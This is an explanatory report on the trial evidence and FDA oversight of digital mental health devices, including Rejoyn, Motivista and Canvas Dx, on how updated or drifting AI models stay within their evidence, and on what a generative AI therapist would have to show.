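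The analysis of everyone randomised is the best argument for Rejoyn. The investigators had planned it as a supporting analysis, and including everyone is normally better practice because it preserves the balance that random assignment creates.

This analysis is less persuasive here than usual. It added 32 people, at least 19 of whom had used their app but lacked the MADRS scores needed for the primary analysis. The analysts filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which estimates missing scores from the available data.

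The p-value fell mainly because the estimated difference rose from 1.78 to 2.12 points after the analysts added people whose outcomes they mostly had to estimate. In the sponsored video, the psychiatrist John Docherty instead attributes the lower p-value mainly to the greater statistical power of a larger group. But the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimated difference, hardly changed. Hudgens and colleagues report that it went from 0.93 to 0.92 points. If the difference had stayed at 1.78 points, the p-value would still have been about 0.053.

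On their respective rating scales, patients and their clinicians both reported more improvement with Rejoyn. These results would remain significant after correcting for the testing of three secondary scales, so they support a benefit. But the effect size was about 0.3 on both scales, compared with about 0.2 on the MADRS, which was scored by independent raters who had the least contact with patients. Imperfect blinding could produce this pattern, as could chance or differences in what the scales measure.

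Among people who also had at least moderate anxiety, Rejoyn's advantage on the MADRS was 3.62 points (p = 0.0099), twice its advantage in the whole group. The investigators had planned this comparison, but it was one of several, and they did not correct for multiple testing. A new trial in anxious patients would have to confirm the result.

Four weeks after treatment ended, both groups had improved further and the difference between them had shrunk to 1.03 points. In its summary, Otsuka describes the effect as persisting but acknowledges that the remaining difference was not clinically significant.

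At six weeks, people who completed at least 12 of the 18 sessions had a 1.74-point advantage over the sham, compared with 1.78 points in the whole group, although Otsuka reports a larger effect in those who completed at least 12. The advantage was larger at ten weeks, and in people who had completed every session. Patients decide for themselves whether to finish, so these are no longer comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

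The trial raised few safety concerns. Staff asked participants directly about adverse events, and the investigators attributed none to Rejoyn. During treatment, six people in the Rejoyn group and nine in the sham group reported clinically important suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

### Did patients notice a difference?

An average difference of less than 2 points on a 60-point scale could mean that most patients gained almost nothing while a few gained a lot. To investigate this after the trial, Hudgens and colleagues, including employees of Otsuka and Click Therapeutics (Rejoyn's original developer), compared MADRS scores with two scales that are easier to interpret. They concluded that a patient would need to improve by 8 or 10 points for the change to be meaningful.

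About 50% of the Rejoyn group and 45% of the sham group improved by at least 8 points. For 10 points, the figures were 45% and 35%. If these differences are real, Rejoyn helps about one extra patient in 19 reach the lower threshold and one in 11 reach the higher. Both results are also compatible with no benefit.

Hudgens and colleagues also express the 5-percentage-point gap as 24% higher odds of meaningful improvement, which sounds much larger. They add that the average patient passed the 8-point threshold with Rejoyn (9.07 points) but not with the sham (7.53 points). This contrast depends on the threshold falling between two similar averages. Hudgens and colleagues advise caution because they derived the thresholds from the same trial in which they applied them.

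### How the companies described Mirai

Click Therapeutics attributed Rejoyn's clearance to a trial with "consistent evidence of effectiveness", and its announcement does not mention that the trial missed its primary endpoint. In the sponsored video, Docherty gives the p-value of 0.0568 but does not compare it with the threshold of 0.049 before moving on to the more favourable analysis. A clinician who does not know the threshold could easily not realise that the trial had missed its primary endpoint, especially as Docherty introduces the results as "very reassuring".

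The FDA still cleared Rejoyn. The special controls do not require a trial to meet its primary endpoint, and the FDA could also consider the results on the other scales and the app's low risk. Mirai makes a small benefit likely, but the evidence is weaker than it would have been if the primary analysis had succeeded.

### The CONVOKE trial

The negative symptoms of schizophrenia are reductions or losses of ability or feeling. Lakhan and colleagues divide them into experiential symptoms, which include loss of motivation, pleasure and interest in other people, and expressive symptoms, which include reduced speech and facial expression. Antipsychotic drugs reduce hallucinations and delusions in many people but do little for either group of negative symptoms.

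Motivista, developed as CT-155, is a 16-week course for people who already take antipsychotic medication. The first three weeks introduce the app and explain the illness. For the next 12 weeks, patients work towards personal goals, practise social skills and learn to question defeatist beliefs, such as the belief that trying is pointless because they will fail. In the last week, they review their progress and plan how to keep using what they have learned. The daily activities should take less than ten minutes.

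CONVOKE took place at 66 sites in the United States and ended in July 2025. According to the FDA file on Motivista, the investigators screened 1,205 people and randomly assigned 227 to Motivista and 230 to the control app. Participants had moderate to severe problems with motivation and pleasure and had been on stable medication for at least 12 weeks.

The primary endpoint was the change after 16 weeks on the motivation and pleasure part of the Clinical Assessment Interview for Negative Symptoms (CAINS-MAP). This part has nine items, each scored on a five-point scale, so possible totals span 36 points. The CONVOKE investigators used everyone randomised as the population for their primary analysis, unlike the Mirai investigators.

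*App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that *JAMA Network Open* published the results on 25 September 2026. Kuntz reports that scores improved by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control app. The effect size was 0.36 (p = 0.0003). There were no serious treatment-related adverse events.

This result is much clearer than Mirai's. It also matches the investigators' expectations, since they had sized the trial to detect an effect of 0.35.

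### What "62%" means

Kuntz describes the result as a "62% relative improvement". That figure is the difference between the groups divided by the improvement in the control group:

(6.8 − 4.2) / 4.2 = 2.6 / 4.2 = 0.62

The 62% figure does not mean that 62% of patients improved or that symptoms fell by 62%. Because it is a ratio, it also does not show how large the benefit was. Score improvements of 0.68 and 0.42 points would have given the same figure.

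The effect size is more informative because it takes into account how much patients vary. It can also be turned into a probability. Suppose someone picks one patient at random from each group. If changes in score follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the chance that the treated patient improved more is:

probability = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.36 / 1.41) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The Motivista patient would improve more in about 60 of every 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if Motivista had no effect. For Rejoyn, with an effect size of about 0.2, the figure is about 56.

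An effect of this size may still be worthwhile because no other treatment has FDA authorisation for negative symptoms, whereas a doctor treating depression can choose among many drugs and types of therapy. The control group also received education about schizophrenia. If that education helped, the benefit of Motivista over no app could be larger than 2.6 points.

CONVOKE does not show whether the benefit lasts. The investigators followed participants for four weeks after treatment to check safety, but did not repeat the CAINS interview. Click is running an extension study, but it has no control group, so it will be difficult to separate lasting effects of the app from other causes of improvement.

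It is also unclear whether Motivista helps with expressive symptoms. The FDA's indication covers negative symptoms in general, but the primary endpoint measured only motivation and pleasure. Expressive symptoms were a secondary outcome, and the investigators did not correct the secondary results for multiple testing.

### When the FDA cleared Motivista

The FDA received the application on 16 December 2025 and cleared the app on 30 July 2026, according to the agency's database record, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The review took about seven and a half months, even though Motivista had held breakthrough designation since December 2023. The clearance date is easy to get wrong because Click did not announce the decision until 5 October, ten days after the trial results appeared.

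Motivista was cleared by comparison with its predicate, Rejoyn, which missed the primary endpoint in its own trial. The evidence that Motivista works, however, comes from the CONVOKE trial.

### Who was missing from the trials

Both trials turned away more than 60% of the people they screened. Many of the eligibility rules are sensible for a trial, but they exclude patients whom doctors see every day.

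Mirai excluded people for whom more than one antidepressant had failed in their current episode, as well as people who had already tried a full course of CBT without success. Its results therefore provide little information about hard-to-treat depression. The trial also excluded people over 64. Of the participants, 86% were women and 78% were White.

The CONVOKE participants were more varied. About 53% were Black and 40% White, 61% were men, and 80% were unemployed. Nearly two-thirds had an income below $25,000 a year. An app is supposed to reach people with little money, who often have less access to specialist therapy. But participants needed stable housing and a smartphone that nobody else used, so the trial left out some of the poorest patients. It also excluded people with a moderate to severe substance use disorder, recent suicidal behaviour or a recent hospital stay for schizophrenia.

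CONVOKE included few young adults. The average age was 46, and 83% of participants had been diagnosed more than five years earlier. For medical devices, the FDA counts people under 22 as paediatric patients, and so few participants were aged 18 to 21 that the agency needed supporting data to extend the results to that group. It is uncertain whether Motivista works as well soon after schizophrenia begins.

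Neither trial admitted people who were having psychotherapy or had recently had it. This makes the effect of the app easier to isolate, but leaves no evidence on whether either app adds any benefit for patients who already see a therapist.

### How the evidence varies between products

The differences that Albitar and colleagues found between authorised products concern the quantity, independence and clinical relevance of the evidence.

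The choice of control probably explains some of the variation. The table compares the main results for six products with an effect size measured against a control.

| Product | Control | Main outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaylightRx | Online education about anxiety | Anxiety | 1.09 |
| SleepioRx | Education about sleep habits | Insomnia | 0.6 |
| Motivista | Control app with education and check-ins | Negative symptoms | 0.36 |
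| EndeavorRx | Word game | Computerised attention test | About 0.3 |
| Rejoyn | Control app with a shapes exercise | Depression | About 0.2 |
| Prismira | Sham games | Computerised attention test | About 0.2 |

The two largest effects come from trials that gave the control group educational material, and the four smallest come from trials that gave it a control app or game. Patients may find an app or game more convincing as a treatment than information pages, which would make the control group improve more and shrink the difference between the groups.

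The controls cannot fully explain the results, because the products also treat different disorders by different methods. DaylightRx and SleepioRx treat anxiety and insomnia with CBT, which is well established for both. The memory exercises and games have less research behind them. MamaLift Plus is also an exception to the pattern, because its trial found a very large difference even against a sham app, although the study had several weaknesses.

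The evidence for Rejoyn is more clinically relevant than the evidence for EndeavorRx, even though only EndeavorRx met its primary endpoint. Rejoyn's trial, Mirai, measured symptoms of depression, while EndeavorRx's primary endpoint was performance on a computer test.

The National Institute on Drug Abuse, a public body, ran the main trial of reSET. Companies with a commercial interest in the apps ran Mirai and CONVOKE, and their employees helped to write the CONVOKE protocol and the later analysis of Mirai. This involvement gives readers good reason to check whether a company's headline figure comes from the analysis it had planned. It does not make the results wrong, and both trials had stronger controls than reSET's.

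## How can a treatment that adapts or is updated stay within its evidence?

A trial tests one version of a product in one group of patients. If the company later changes the software, the trial supports the new version only as far as it behaves like the tested one, and someone has to check that. For an app made of written lessons, the check can be as simple as the FDA's comparison of reSET's desktop and phone versions. Machine learning models are harder to compare, because retraining on slightly different data can change a model's answers in ways a reviewer would not notice by reading the code.

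### Four kinds of adaptation

People call several quite different products "adaptive", and one trial supports some of them much better than others.

Many treatment apps adjust to the patient by fixed rules. EndeavorRx gets harder or easier depending on how well the child plays, but the rules for adjusting it are the same for every child. The STARS-ADHD trial therefore tested those rules and the difficulty levels they produced. The result should hold for later players who resemble the participants, but a much weaker or stronger player might be given levels that hardly anyone in the trial saw.

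A **trained but locked model** gets its rules from data instead of a programmer. The developer runs a learning program on many examples with known answers, then freezes the result, so the same input always gives the same output. A trial measures the accuracy of the exact model the company sells, but only for people like those in the trial.

A company can also **retrain a model between versions**, keeping each version locked while it is on sale. A trial of version 1 did not test version 2, which may be more accurate overall but less accurate for girls or very young children. The old trial still shows that the inputs contain enough information for a model to use, and it sets a level of accuracy for the new version to match.

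Finally, a **model that changes in use** has no stable version to test. The FDA's 2025 briefing describes "continuous adjustment based on localized live data". Two clinics that started with the same model could have different ones a few months later, and no trial would have tested either. A trial of such a product tests its learning procedure, and shows that the procedure produced good models from the data available during the trial. The procedure might do worse with other data, so the product needs limits on how much it can change and repeated tests as it changes.

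A product can even change without any action by its maker. Generative AI devices often rely on rapidly changing models developed by other companies, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024).

### How Canvas Dx works

Canvas Dx helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 6 years whose parents or clinicians are worried about their development. It is a well-documented example of authorised machine learning in this field, although it is not a treatment. The FDA granted its De Novo request on 2 June 2021.

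The model combines three sets of answers, which Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, describe in detail:

- A parent or other caregiver answers 18 or 21 questions, depending on the child's age, in a phone app.
- The caregiver uploads two home videos. A trained analyst, who has at least a master's degree and five years' experience with autistic children, watches them and answers 28 or 33 questions.
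- The child's clinician answers 13 to 15 questions.

None of the three people sees the others' answers. The model is a set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It turns the answers into a single score between 1 and 6. A score above an upper threshold is positive for autism, and a score below a lower threshold is negative. The software returns no result for scores in between, an outcome the company, Cognoa, now calls "indeterminate".

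This option makes the product safer, because a clinician who gets no answer knows to investigate further. It also makes accuracy figures easy to misread, since a model can look very accurate if it answers only the easy cases.

### What the Canvas Dx trial found

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports the main trial of Canvas Dx, which took place at 14 US sites. The FDA's decision summary, in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, gives the full results. Of 711 children enrolled, 425 completed both the Canvas Dx assessment and a specialist assessment. A specialist examined each child, and one or two others reviewed the case without knowing the software's result. The majority view counted as the correct diagnosis.

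| Software's result | Autistic children | Other children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

For a clinician interpreting a result, the most important measures are the positive and negative predictive values, which are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. Here they were 81% (63 of 78) and 98% (56 of 57), well above the company's targets of 65% and 85%.

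But the software gave an answer for only 135 children (32%). It identified about half of the autistic children and ruled out autism in 18% of the others.

When it announced the decision, the FDA wrote that the device was accurate in 98.4% of patients with autism. That figure is 63 of 64 and excludes the 58 autistic children who got no result. The FDA included those children when it reported one false negative among 122. A reader who assumed that both figures covered the same group would think the software had recognised 120 of the 122 autistic children, when it had recognised 63.

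### Later studies of Canvas Dx

Clinicians have since used the product in ordinary practice. Albitar and colleagues cite a post-launch analysis of 254 children. Sohl and colleagues studied the product in primary care, and Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu tried it in a specialist clinic in Washington, DC (*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, 2026).

| Setting | Children | Got an answer | Positive results correct | Negative results correct |
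|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trial | 425 | 32% | 81% | 98% |
| Primary care, 2022 to 2023 | 80 | 52.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Use after launch | 254 | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| Specialist clinic, 2025 | 28 | 79% | 94% | 80% |

The perfect agreement in primary care is weaker evidence than it looks because clinicians saw the software's result before making the final diagnosis that investigators used to check it. The result could have influenced that diagnosis. Cognoa also sponsored the study and employed some of its authors.

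The share of children who got a definite result rose partly because the software changed. In 2023 Cognoa adjusted the model's thresholds to produce more definite results, according to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*. Moving the thresholds closer together turns some indeterminate results into positive or negative ones. This usually leads to more mistakes, because the scores in the middle are the least certain.

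The public record makes it hard to match these studies to versions of the software. The FDA's 2025 file on Canvas Dx does not mention a change in 2023. It describes the device as identical to the one authorised in 2021 and repeats the 32% figure from the trial. A clinician reading that file would expect to get an answer in about a third of cases, but recent users got one in well over half.

### The same model in a different clinic

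Predictive values can change even when the software does not, because they depend on how common autism is among the children tested. Suppose the model keeps its trial accuracy among children who get an answer, correctly labelling 98.4% of the autistic children and 78.9% of the others. The positive predictive value is then:

PPV = (0.984 × share autistic) / (0.984 × share autistic + 0.211 × share not autistic)

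| Share autistic among children who get an answer | Positive results correct | Negative results correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 99.5% |
| 47% (main trial) | 81% | 98% |
| 77% (specialist clinic) | 94% | 94% |

In a clinic where autism is uncommon, nearly half of the positive results could be wrong, even with the same code and an accurate trial report. Differences in prevalence probably also explain part of the improvement after launch, since more than half of those 254 children were autistic, compared with 29% in the trial.

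The 94% for positive results matches what Resnik and colleagues observed. Their 80% for negative results is lower than the calculation predicts, but only five children had negative results, and the software classified four of them correctly.

### Has the FDA authorised AI for mental health?

In its November 2025 briefing, the FDA said it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none for mental health uses, and described its authorised digital mental health devices as non-AI technologies. But the briefing counts autism diagnosis aids as digital mental health devices, and the FDA's file on one such aid, Canvas Dx, describes a machine learning algorithm.

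These statements cannot all be correct. Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, made a narrower claim at the advisory committee meeting that the agency's briefing was written for. According to the FDA's summary, she said that none of the 1,200 devices involved generative AI for mental health conditions. Canvas Dx fits that claim because its model chooses between three fixed results.

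The broader statement may come from the way the FDA files its devices. The FDA (2022) order that put autism diagnosis aids in class II is in the neurological device regulations, and the agency's neurology panel reviewed Canvas Dx, so someone who searched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices for psychiatric products could easily miss it. But the rules for therapy apps such as reSET are there too, and the briefing counts those apps as mental health devices, so the filing does not justify the statement. Tarver's wording is accurate because by late 2025 the FDA had authorised machine learning for autism diagnosis, but no generative AI for any mental health condition.

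### When a software change needs a new submission

For a device with 510(k) clearance, federal regulations require a new submission for a major change in the intended use or for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design.

If Cognoa began selling Canvas Dx as a stand-alone test, that would be a major change in intended use, because the FDA authorised it only as an aid to diagnosis. If Otsuka replaced the faces in Rejoyn's memory exercise with something else, the intended use would stay the same, but the change could significantly affect whether the app works. Correcting a spelling mistake in a therapy lesson would neither change the intended use nor significantly affect whether the treatment works.

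A manufacturer must make a submission for a change that could have a significant effect, even if it believes the change is an improvement. When no submission is necessary, the manufacturer must still review and approve the change and keep a record of it.

Ten updates might each be too minor to need an FDA submission but together produce a noticeably different product. A sensible company will therefore compare each update with the version the FDA last cleared, as well as with the version it replaces.

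The ordinary rule fits machine learning poorly. Retraining is usually meant to change the model's answers, so almost any worthwhile retraining could significantly affect effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain twice a year might need two clearances a year, and might decide to leave an outdated model on sale instead.

### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan avoids these repeated submissions. The company describes future changes, with tests and limits, and the FDA reviews the plan as part of an application. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the company can then make any change consistent with the plan without a new 510(k). If it departs from the plan in a way that meets either condition for a new submission, the law requires it to apply again before selling the changed device.

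The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime was still a draft in November 2025. The agency has since asked for views on generative AI. In its reply, ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, called for the kind of plans covered by the 2024 guidance (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

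A predetermined change control plan sets out the planned changes, the protocol for testing them and an assessment of their impact. The FDA cleared one for Canvas Dx on 11 April 2025.

Cognoa may make three types of planned change: moving the decision thresholds, retraining the model on new data, and adding new questions about behaviour to the existing questionnaires. Retraining can alter the decision trees but must keep the same general design and inputs. New questions must concern things that people can observe or report, so the company could not add a blood test or an eye-tracking camera. All changes must stay within the cleared indications, so extending the product to ten-year-olds would need a new submission.

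The **test protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It should also fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results. According to the public summary of the Canvas Dx plan, every change must go through performance evaluation and software testing, but the summary does not include the pass marks. If Cognoa only had to meet the original trial's targets of 65% and 85%, an update could pass even if it were much less accurate than the version in the trial.

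In the **impact assessment**, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how its tests will control the risks. For Canvas Dx, moving the thresholds could give more families an answer but also produce more wrong answers. The company should also consider combinations of changes, because thresholds that suit the current model may not suit a retrained one.

Cognoa did no new clinical testing for the 2025 clearance. That is reasonable for the existing device, because the plan did not immediately change it. But the FDA was agreeing to future versions, whose quality depends on the protocol and on whether the company follows it.

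A plan for software that updates itself would need to include more. The FDA's briefing lists what the agency would focus on, including limits on automatic updates and a way to track performance over time. The company might also have to tell users when an automatic change takes effect and notify people if the device departs from its plan.

### A crisis detector that misses nothing in testing

A hypothetical therapy app shows how an update affects the evidence. Its model reads patients' messages and alerts a clinician if someone seems to be in danger of suicide. Before the app goes on sale, the company tests the model on 300 messages from people in a real crisis, and it detects all 300.

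The miss rate in the test is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of detecting all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A detector that misses 1% of crises has about a 5% chance of catching every one in a test of 300. After a perfect score on that test, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%, which would mean about 50 expected misses if the app's users go through 5,000 crises. To lower that bound to 0.1%, or five expected misses in 5,000, it would need about 3,000 test cases without a miss.

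Even that assurance holds only if the 300 messages are a fair sample of the crisis messages the app will receive. If the company collected them from adults who wrote openly about suicide, the bound does not apply to teenagers who only hint at it. The company also has to count false alarms, because a detector that flagged every message would never miss a crisis. Brooke Trainum, a speaker at the FDA's November 2025 meeting, warned that people often ignore frequent alerts.

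### After an update

If the company then retrains the detector to recognise new slang, the 1% bound applies only to the old version. The new version has no bound without further evidence, because retraining could have made it miss phrases that the old one caught.

A change control plan for the detector might look like this:

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain on new messages; same language, patient group and type of alert |
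| Test protocol | 300 new crisis messages that the developers have never seen; no misses allowed; a maximum rate of false alarms; the old version stays in use if the new one fails |
| Impact assessment | Better detection of new slang, against the risk of missing older phrases or sending clinicians too many alerts |

If the retrained detector passes, the company has a new upper bound of about 1%. The test messages must be new to the developers because a model can do well on familiar cases without doing well on others. If the developers repeatedly use the same 300 messages to choose between versions, they will gradually select models that suit those messages, and a perfect score will be weaker evidence each time.

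Passing this test also does not show that the new version is as good as the old one. A detector that misses one crisis in 200 would pass about 22% of the time. If the old version missed one in 1,000, the update could increase the expected misses in 5,000 crises from 5 to 25 without anyone noticing.

Frequent updates make the problem worse because each new version is another chance to pass the test. If the company produces a new version every month and each one truly misses 1% of crises, each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the year's twelve versions passes is about 45%.

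A direct comparison can preserve some of the original assurance. The new version can miss a crisis either because the old version would have missed it too, or because the update introduced the mistake. Its miss rate is therefore no higher than:

old miss rate + share of crises that the old version caught and the new one misses

Suppose the company tests the new version on 3,000 confirmed crises that the old one caught, and the new version catches them all. The upper bound on the second term is then about 0.1%, so the bound for the new version is about 1.1%, or 55 misses in 5,000 crises. Combining two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence. Still, the company can reuse the original evidence because it has measured how much the detector changed.

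### Drift

A locked model can also become less accurate without an update. This decline, called drift, happens as real-world data become less like the data the developer used. Slang for self-harm changes, for example, so a detector built three years ago may miss newer terms. Clinicians might use Canvas Dx on a different mix of children if paediatricians began referring milder cases.

Software can therefore drift outside its evidence even if no one changes it, and an update to correct the drift needs new tests. Apps with fixed lessons are less prone to this, although a lesson can become dated and a new phone operating system can break an exercise.

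### What companies and patients report after sale

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events and product problems to the FDA. The agency encourages but does not require clinicians, patients and caregivers to report serious adverse events, mistakes in use and treatment failures.

This system can detect a software fault that locks patients out, but it is much less likely to detect a gradual loss of accuracy. A family whose child wrongly gets a negative result may not learn of the mistake for years. If the crisis detector misses a crisis, the clinician may never know that it should have sent an alert. Reports also do not include how many people used the product safely, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

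Active monitoring can fill part of the gap, but it needs correct answers to compare with the software's. For Canvas Dx, specialists have to make their own diagnoses. For the crisis detector, someone has to read messages that the software did not flag. Suppose users send a million messages, including 5,000 from people in crisis, and the detector misses 50. If a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages, the chance of finding at least one missed crisis is about 5%. The company would do better to review messages that scored just below the threshold and to check the earlier messages of any patient who later needed emergency care.

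### Should companies test for drift before sale?

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers that drift analysis must be part of premarket review. Abrams argued that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later, which would be especially risky for generative AI in mental health. The maker of an autonomous product may also use FDA authorisation as a legal defence, which could make it harder for people harmed by the product to get redress.

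Companies can do much of what Abrams wants. They can build a model from older data and test it on newer data to see how quickly accuracy falls. They can test the model in several types of clinic, which would have revealed how much the predictive values of Canvas Dx vary. They can also try out a planned update before sale and give the FDA the results. Premarket testing can show how vulnerable a product is to drift, but it cannot replace later checks because companies cannot test on slang that does not exist yet.

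Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher whose team developed a therapy chatbot, argued that because models change so quickly, developers must keep testing their own products while the FDA audits how they do it. This is more realistic than expecting the agency to test every version. At the same meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research doubted that an understaffed FDA could monitor such products, and called it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly.

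The weakness of Jacobson's proposal is that a developer has a commercial reason to choose tests its product will pass. An audit that only checks whether the company followed its own procedure would not catch this. In the crisis detector example, an auditor would need to see the failed versions as well as the one that passed, and know whether the developers had already used the test messages.

Independent testing would help more. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT asked the FDA to make companies provide an interface through which outside researchers, clinicians and patients could test a model and simulate crises. Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health also wanted independent bodies to take part in monitoring. An outside body could run each new version on a secret set of test messages and report only whether the version passed. The developer would still do most of the work, as Jacobson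 proposed, but could not tune its model to the test.

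## What would a generative AI therapist have to show?

The FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, so there is no precedent for what a company must prove about a generative AI therapist. The closest things to a list of requirements are the advice the FDA's outside advisers gave in November 2025 and a discussion paper the agency published in August 2026, neither of which is binding.

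No generative AI therapist had yet been authorised as of 20 November 2026, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two companies advertise an FDA designation for their chatbots, but a designation does not give them permission to sell the chatbots.

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, under a clinician's supervision in another field of medicine. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), UpDoc's conversation with the patient is built on a fixed protocol. A company could not easily build an AI therapist that way, because in talking therapy the conversation is the treatment.

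### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence for a generative AI therapist comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues reported the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They enrolled 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 used Therabot for four weeks. The other 104 went on a waiting list and had no access to it until the study ended at eight weeks.

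After four weeks, symptom scores among people with depression had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

The changes in depression scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the four-week difference of 3.5 points gives an effect size of about 0.6. Heinz and colleagues report an effect size between 0.8 and 0.9 because they calculated it from a different statistical model.

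Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gives the Therabot trial the top evidence rating, "Excellent". The trial's random assignment supports that rating better than its waiting-list control does. The result includes the effects of hope and attention, so it is not evidence that Therabot works better than Rejoyn, whose trial used a sham app as the control.

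The trial also tested Therabot only with staff monitoring it. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told the FDA's advisers that a classifier looked for signs of crisis and offered ways to get help, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Staff also read every message in near real time, assessed risk when necessary and intervened if a participant needed clinical care. The trial therefore doesn't establish how often an unmonitored version would have missed a crisis or given harmful advice, and a company that sold such a product to 100,000 patients would struggle to read every message.

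A sample of 106 users is also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been almost 3%.

Therabot's development shows that the choice of training material matters. Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and on psychotherapy transcripts, but both approaches produced unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then wrote its own examples based on CBT, with extensive expert review. A trial of Therabot is therefore poor evidence for a general-purpose chatbot or for a competitor trained on other material.

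### Why Woebot closed its app

Woebot was one of the first therapy chatbots, and its replies came mainly from scripts written by its staff. Its maker, Woebot Health, closed the app on 30 June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. Darcy added that the company wanted to use LLMs, but that the FDA had not yet worked out how to regulate them.

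On this account, Woebot could either pay for trials of scripted software that LLMs were making obsolete or rebuild the product on an LLM without knowing what evidence the FDA would accept.

Darcy's explanation is plausible, but it is one company's view of its own failure. Free general-purpose chatbots may also have made a scripted app harder to sell. Other small companies described similar obstacles at the FDA's November 2025 meeting. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi analyses voices for signs of depression, complained of long regulatory cycles and unclear routes to payment.

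### The prescription chatbot

At an online meeting on 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to discuss several versions of a hypothetical product, beginning with the most cautious. In that version, a clinician prescribes an LLM-based chatbot to a patient with major depressive disorder who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. The chatbot is a standalone treatment for use at home by adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

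Because the imaginary chatbot is standalone, it would probably not fit the class that the FDA created for reSET, which covers only software used alongside clinician-supervised treatment. Its maker would then need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

Committee members thought the chatbot could widen access, shorten waiting times and help identify patients who need more care. Their concerns included missed signs of self-harm, false or unsafe advice, bias, loss of privacy and dependence on the product.

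Members wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something stronger than a waiting list. They thought depression questionnaires would not be enough as outcomes, so trials should also measure how well patients function and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. They also wanted trials to exclude few patients and testing to proceed in steps, starting with clinicians overseeing the chatbot.

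The last two requests depend on each other. A chatbot trial that excluded people with more than rare thoughts of self-harm, as the MamaLift Plus trial did, would provide hardly any evidence on how the chatbot handles suicidal patients, which is what the committee most wanted to know. Including these patients is acceptable only if someone is ready to step in, as Therabot's staff were.

Nobody has settled what the control should be. A sham chatbot might talk about hobbies or general health without using any therapeutic technique, but friendly conversation may itself relieve depression. A general-purpose chatbot would be a more practical control, since many people already use one for support. That comparison would show whether the specialised product adds anything, though investigators would have to protect participants in both groups from unsafe replies.

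Either control would require a larger trial than a waiting list does. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect size of 0.6 requires about 44 people per group. If a convincing control halves the effect size to 0.3, the trial needs about 175 per group, before allowing for dropouts.

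Members wanted the company to monitor the product after sale for falling performance and excessive use, and to give patients and clinicians clear ways to report harm. They also wanted it to prevent "scope creep", in which a product gradually takes on uses that nobody has tested.

The label should state that the patient is talking to an AI, what the AI is for and what its limits are. The label should also cover prescribing requirements, what happens in a crisis, privacy, cost and the risk of overuse.

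Labelling may do little for this patient. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Tom Maddox, who took part in the discussion, argued that reminders cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He thought regulators might need to limit what non-human systems are allowed to do.

### Over-the-counter versions

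The FDA then removed the clinician in stages. The committee considered all three over-the-counter versions much riskier than the prescription product.

| Version | What members wanted |
|---|---|
| Sale to people who already have a diagnosis of depression | Mild depression only; strong evidence, equivalent to that for supervised use; reliable proof of diagnosis; long-term safety data; identity controls; a clear route to further care |
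| Diagnosis and treatment of depression with no clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; validated ways to rule out other conditions; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or seek help when the risk is high or the device is uncertain |
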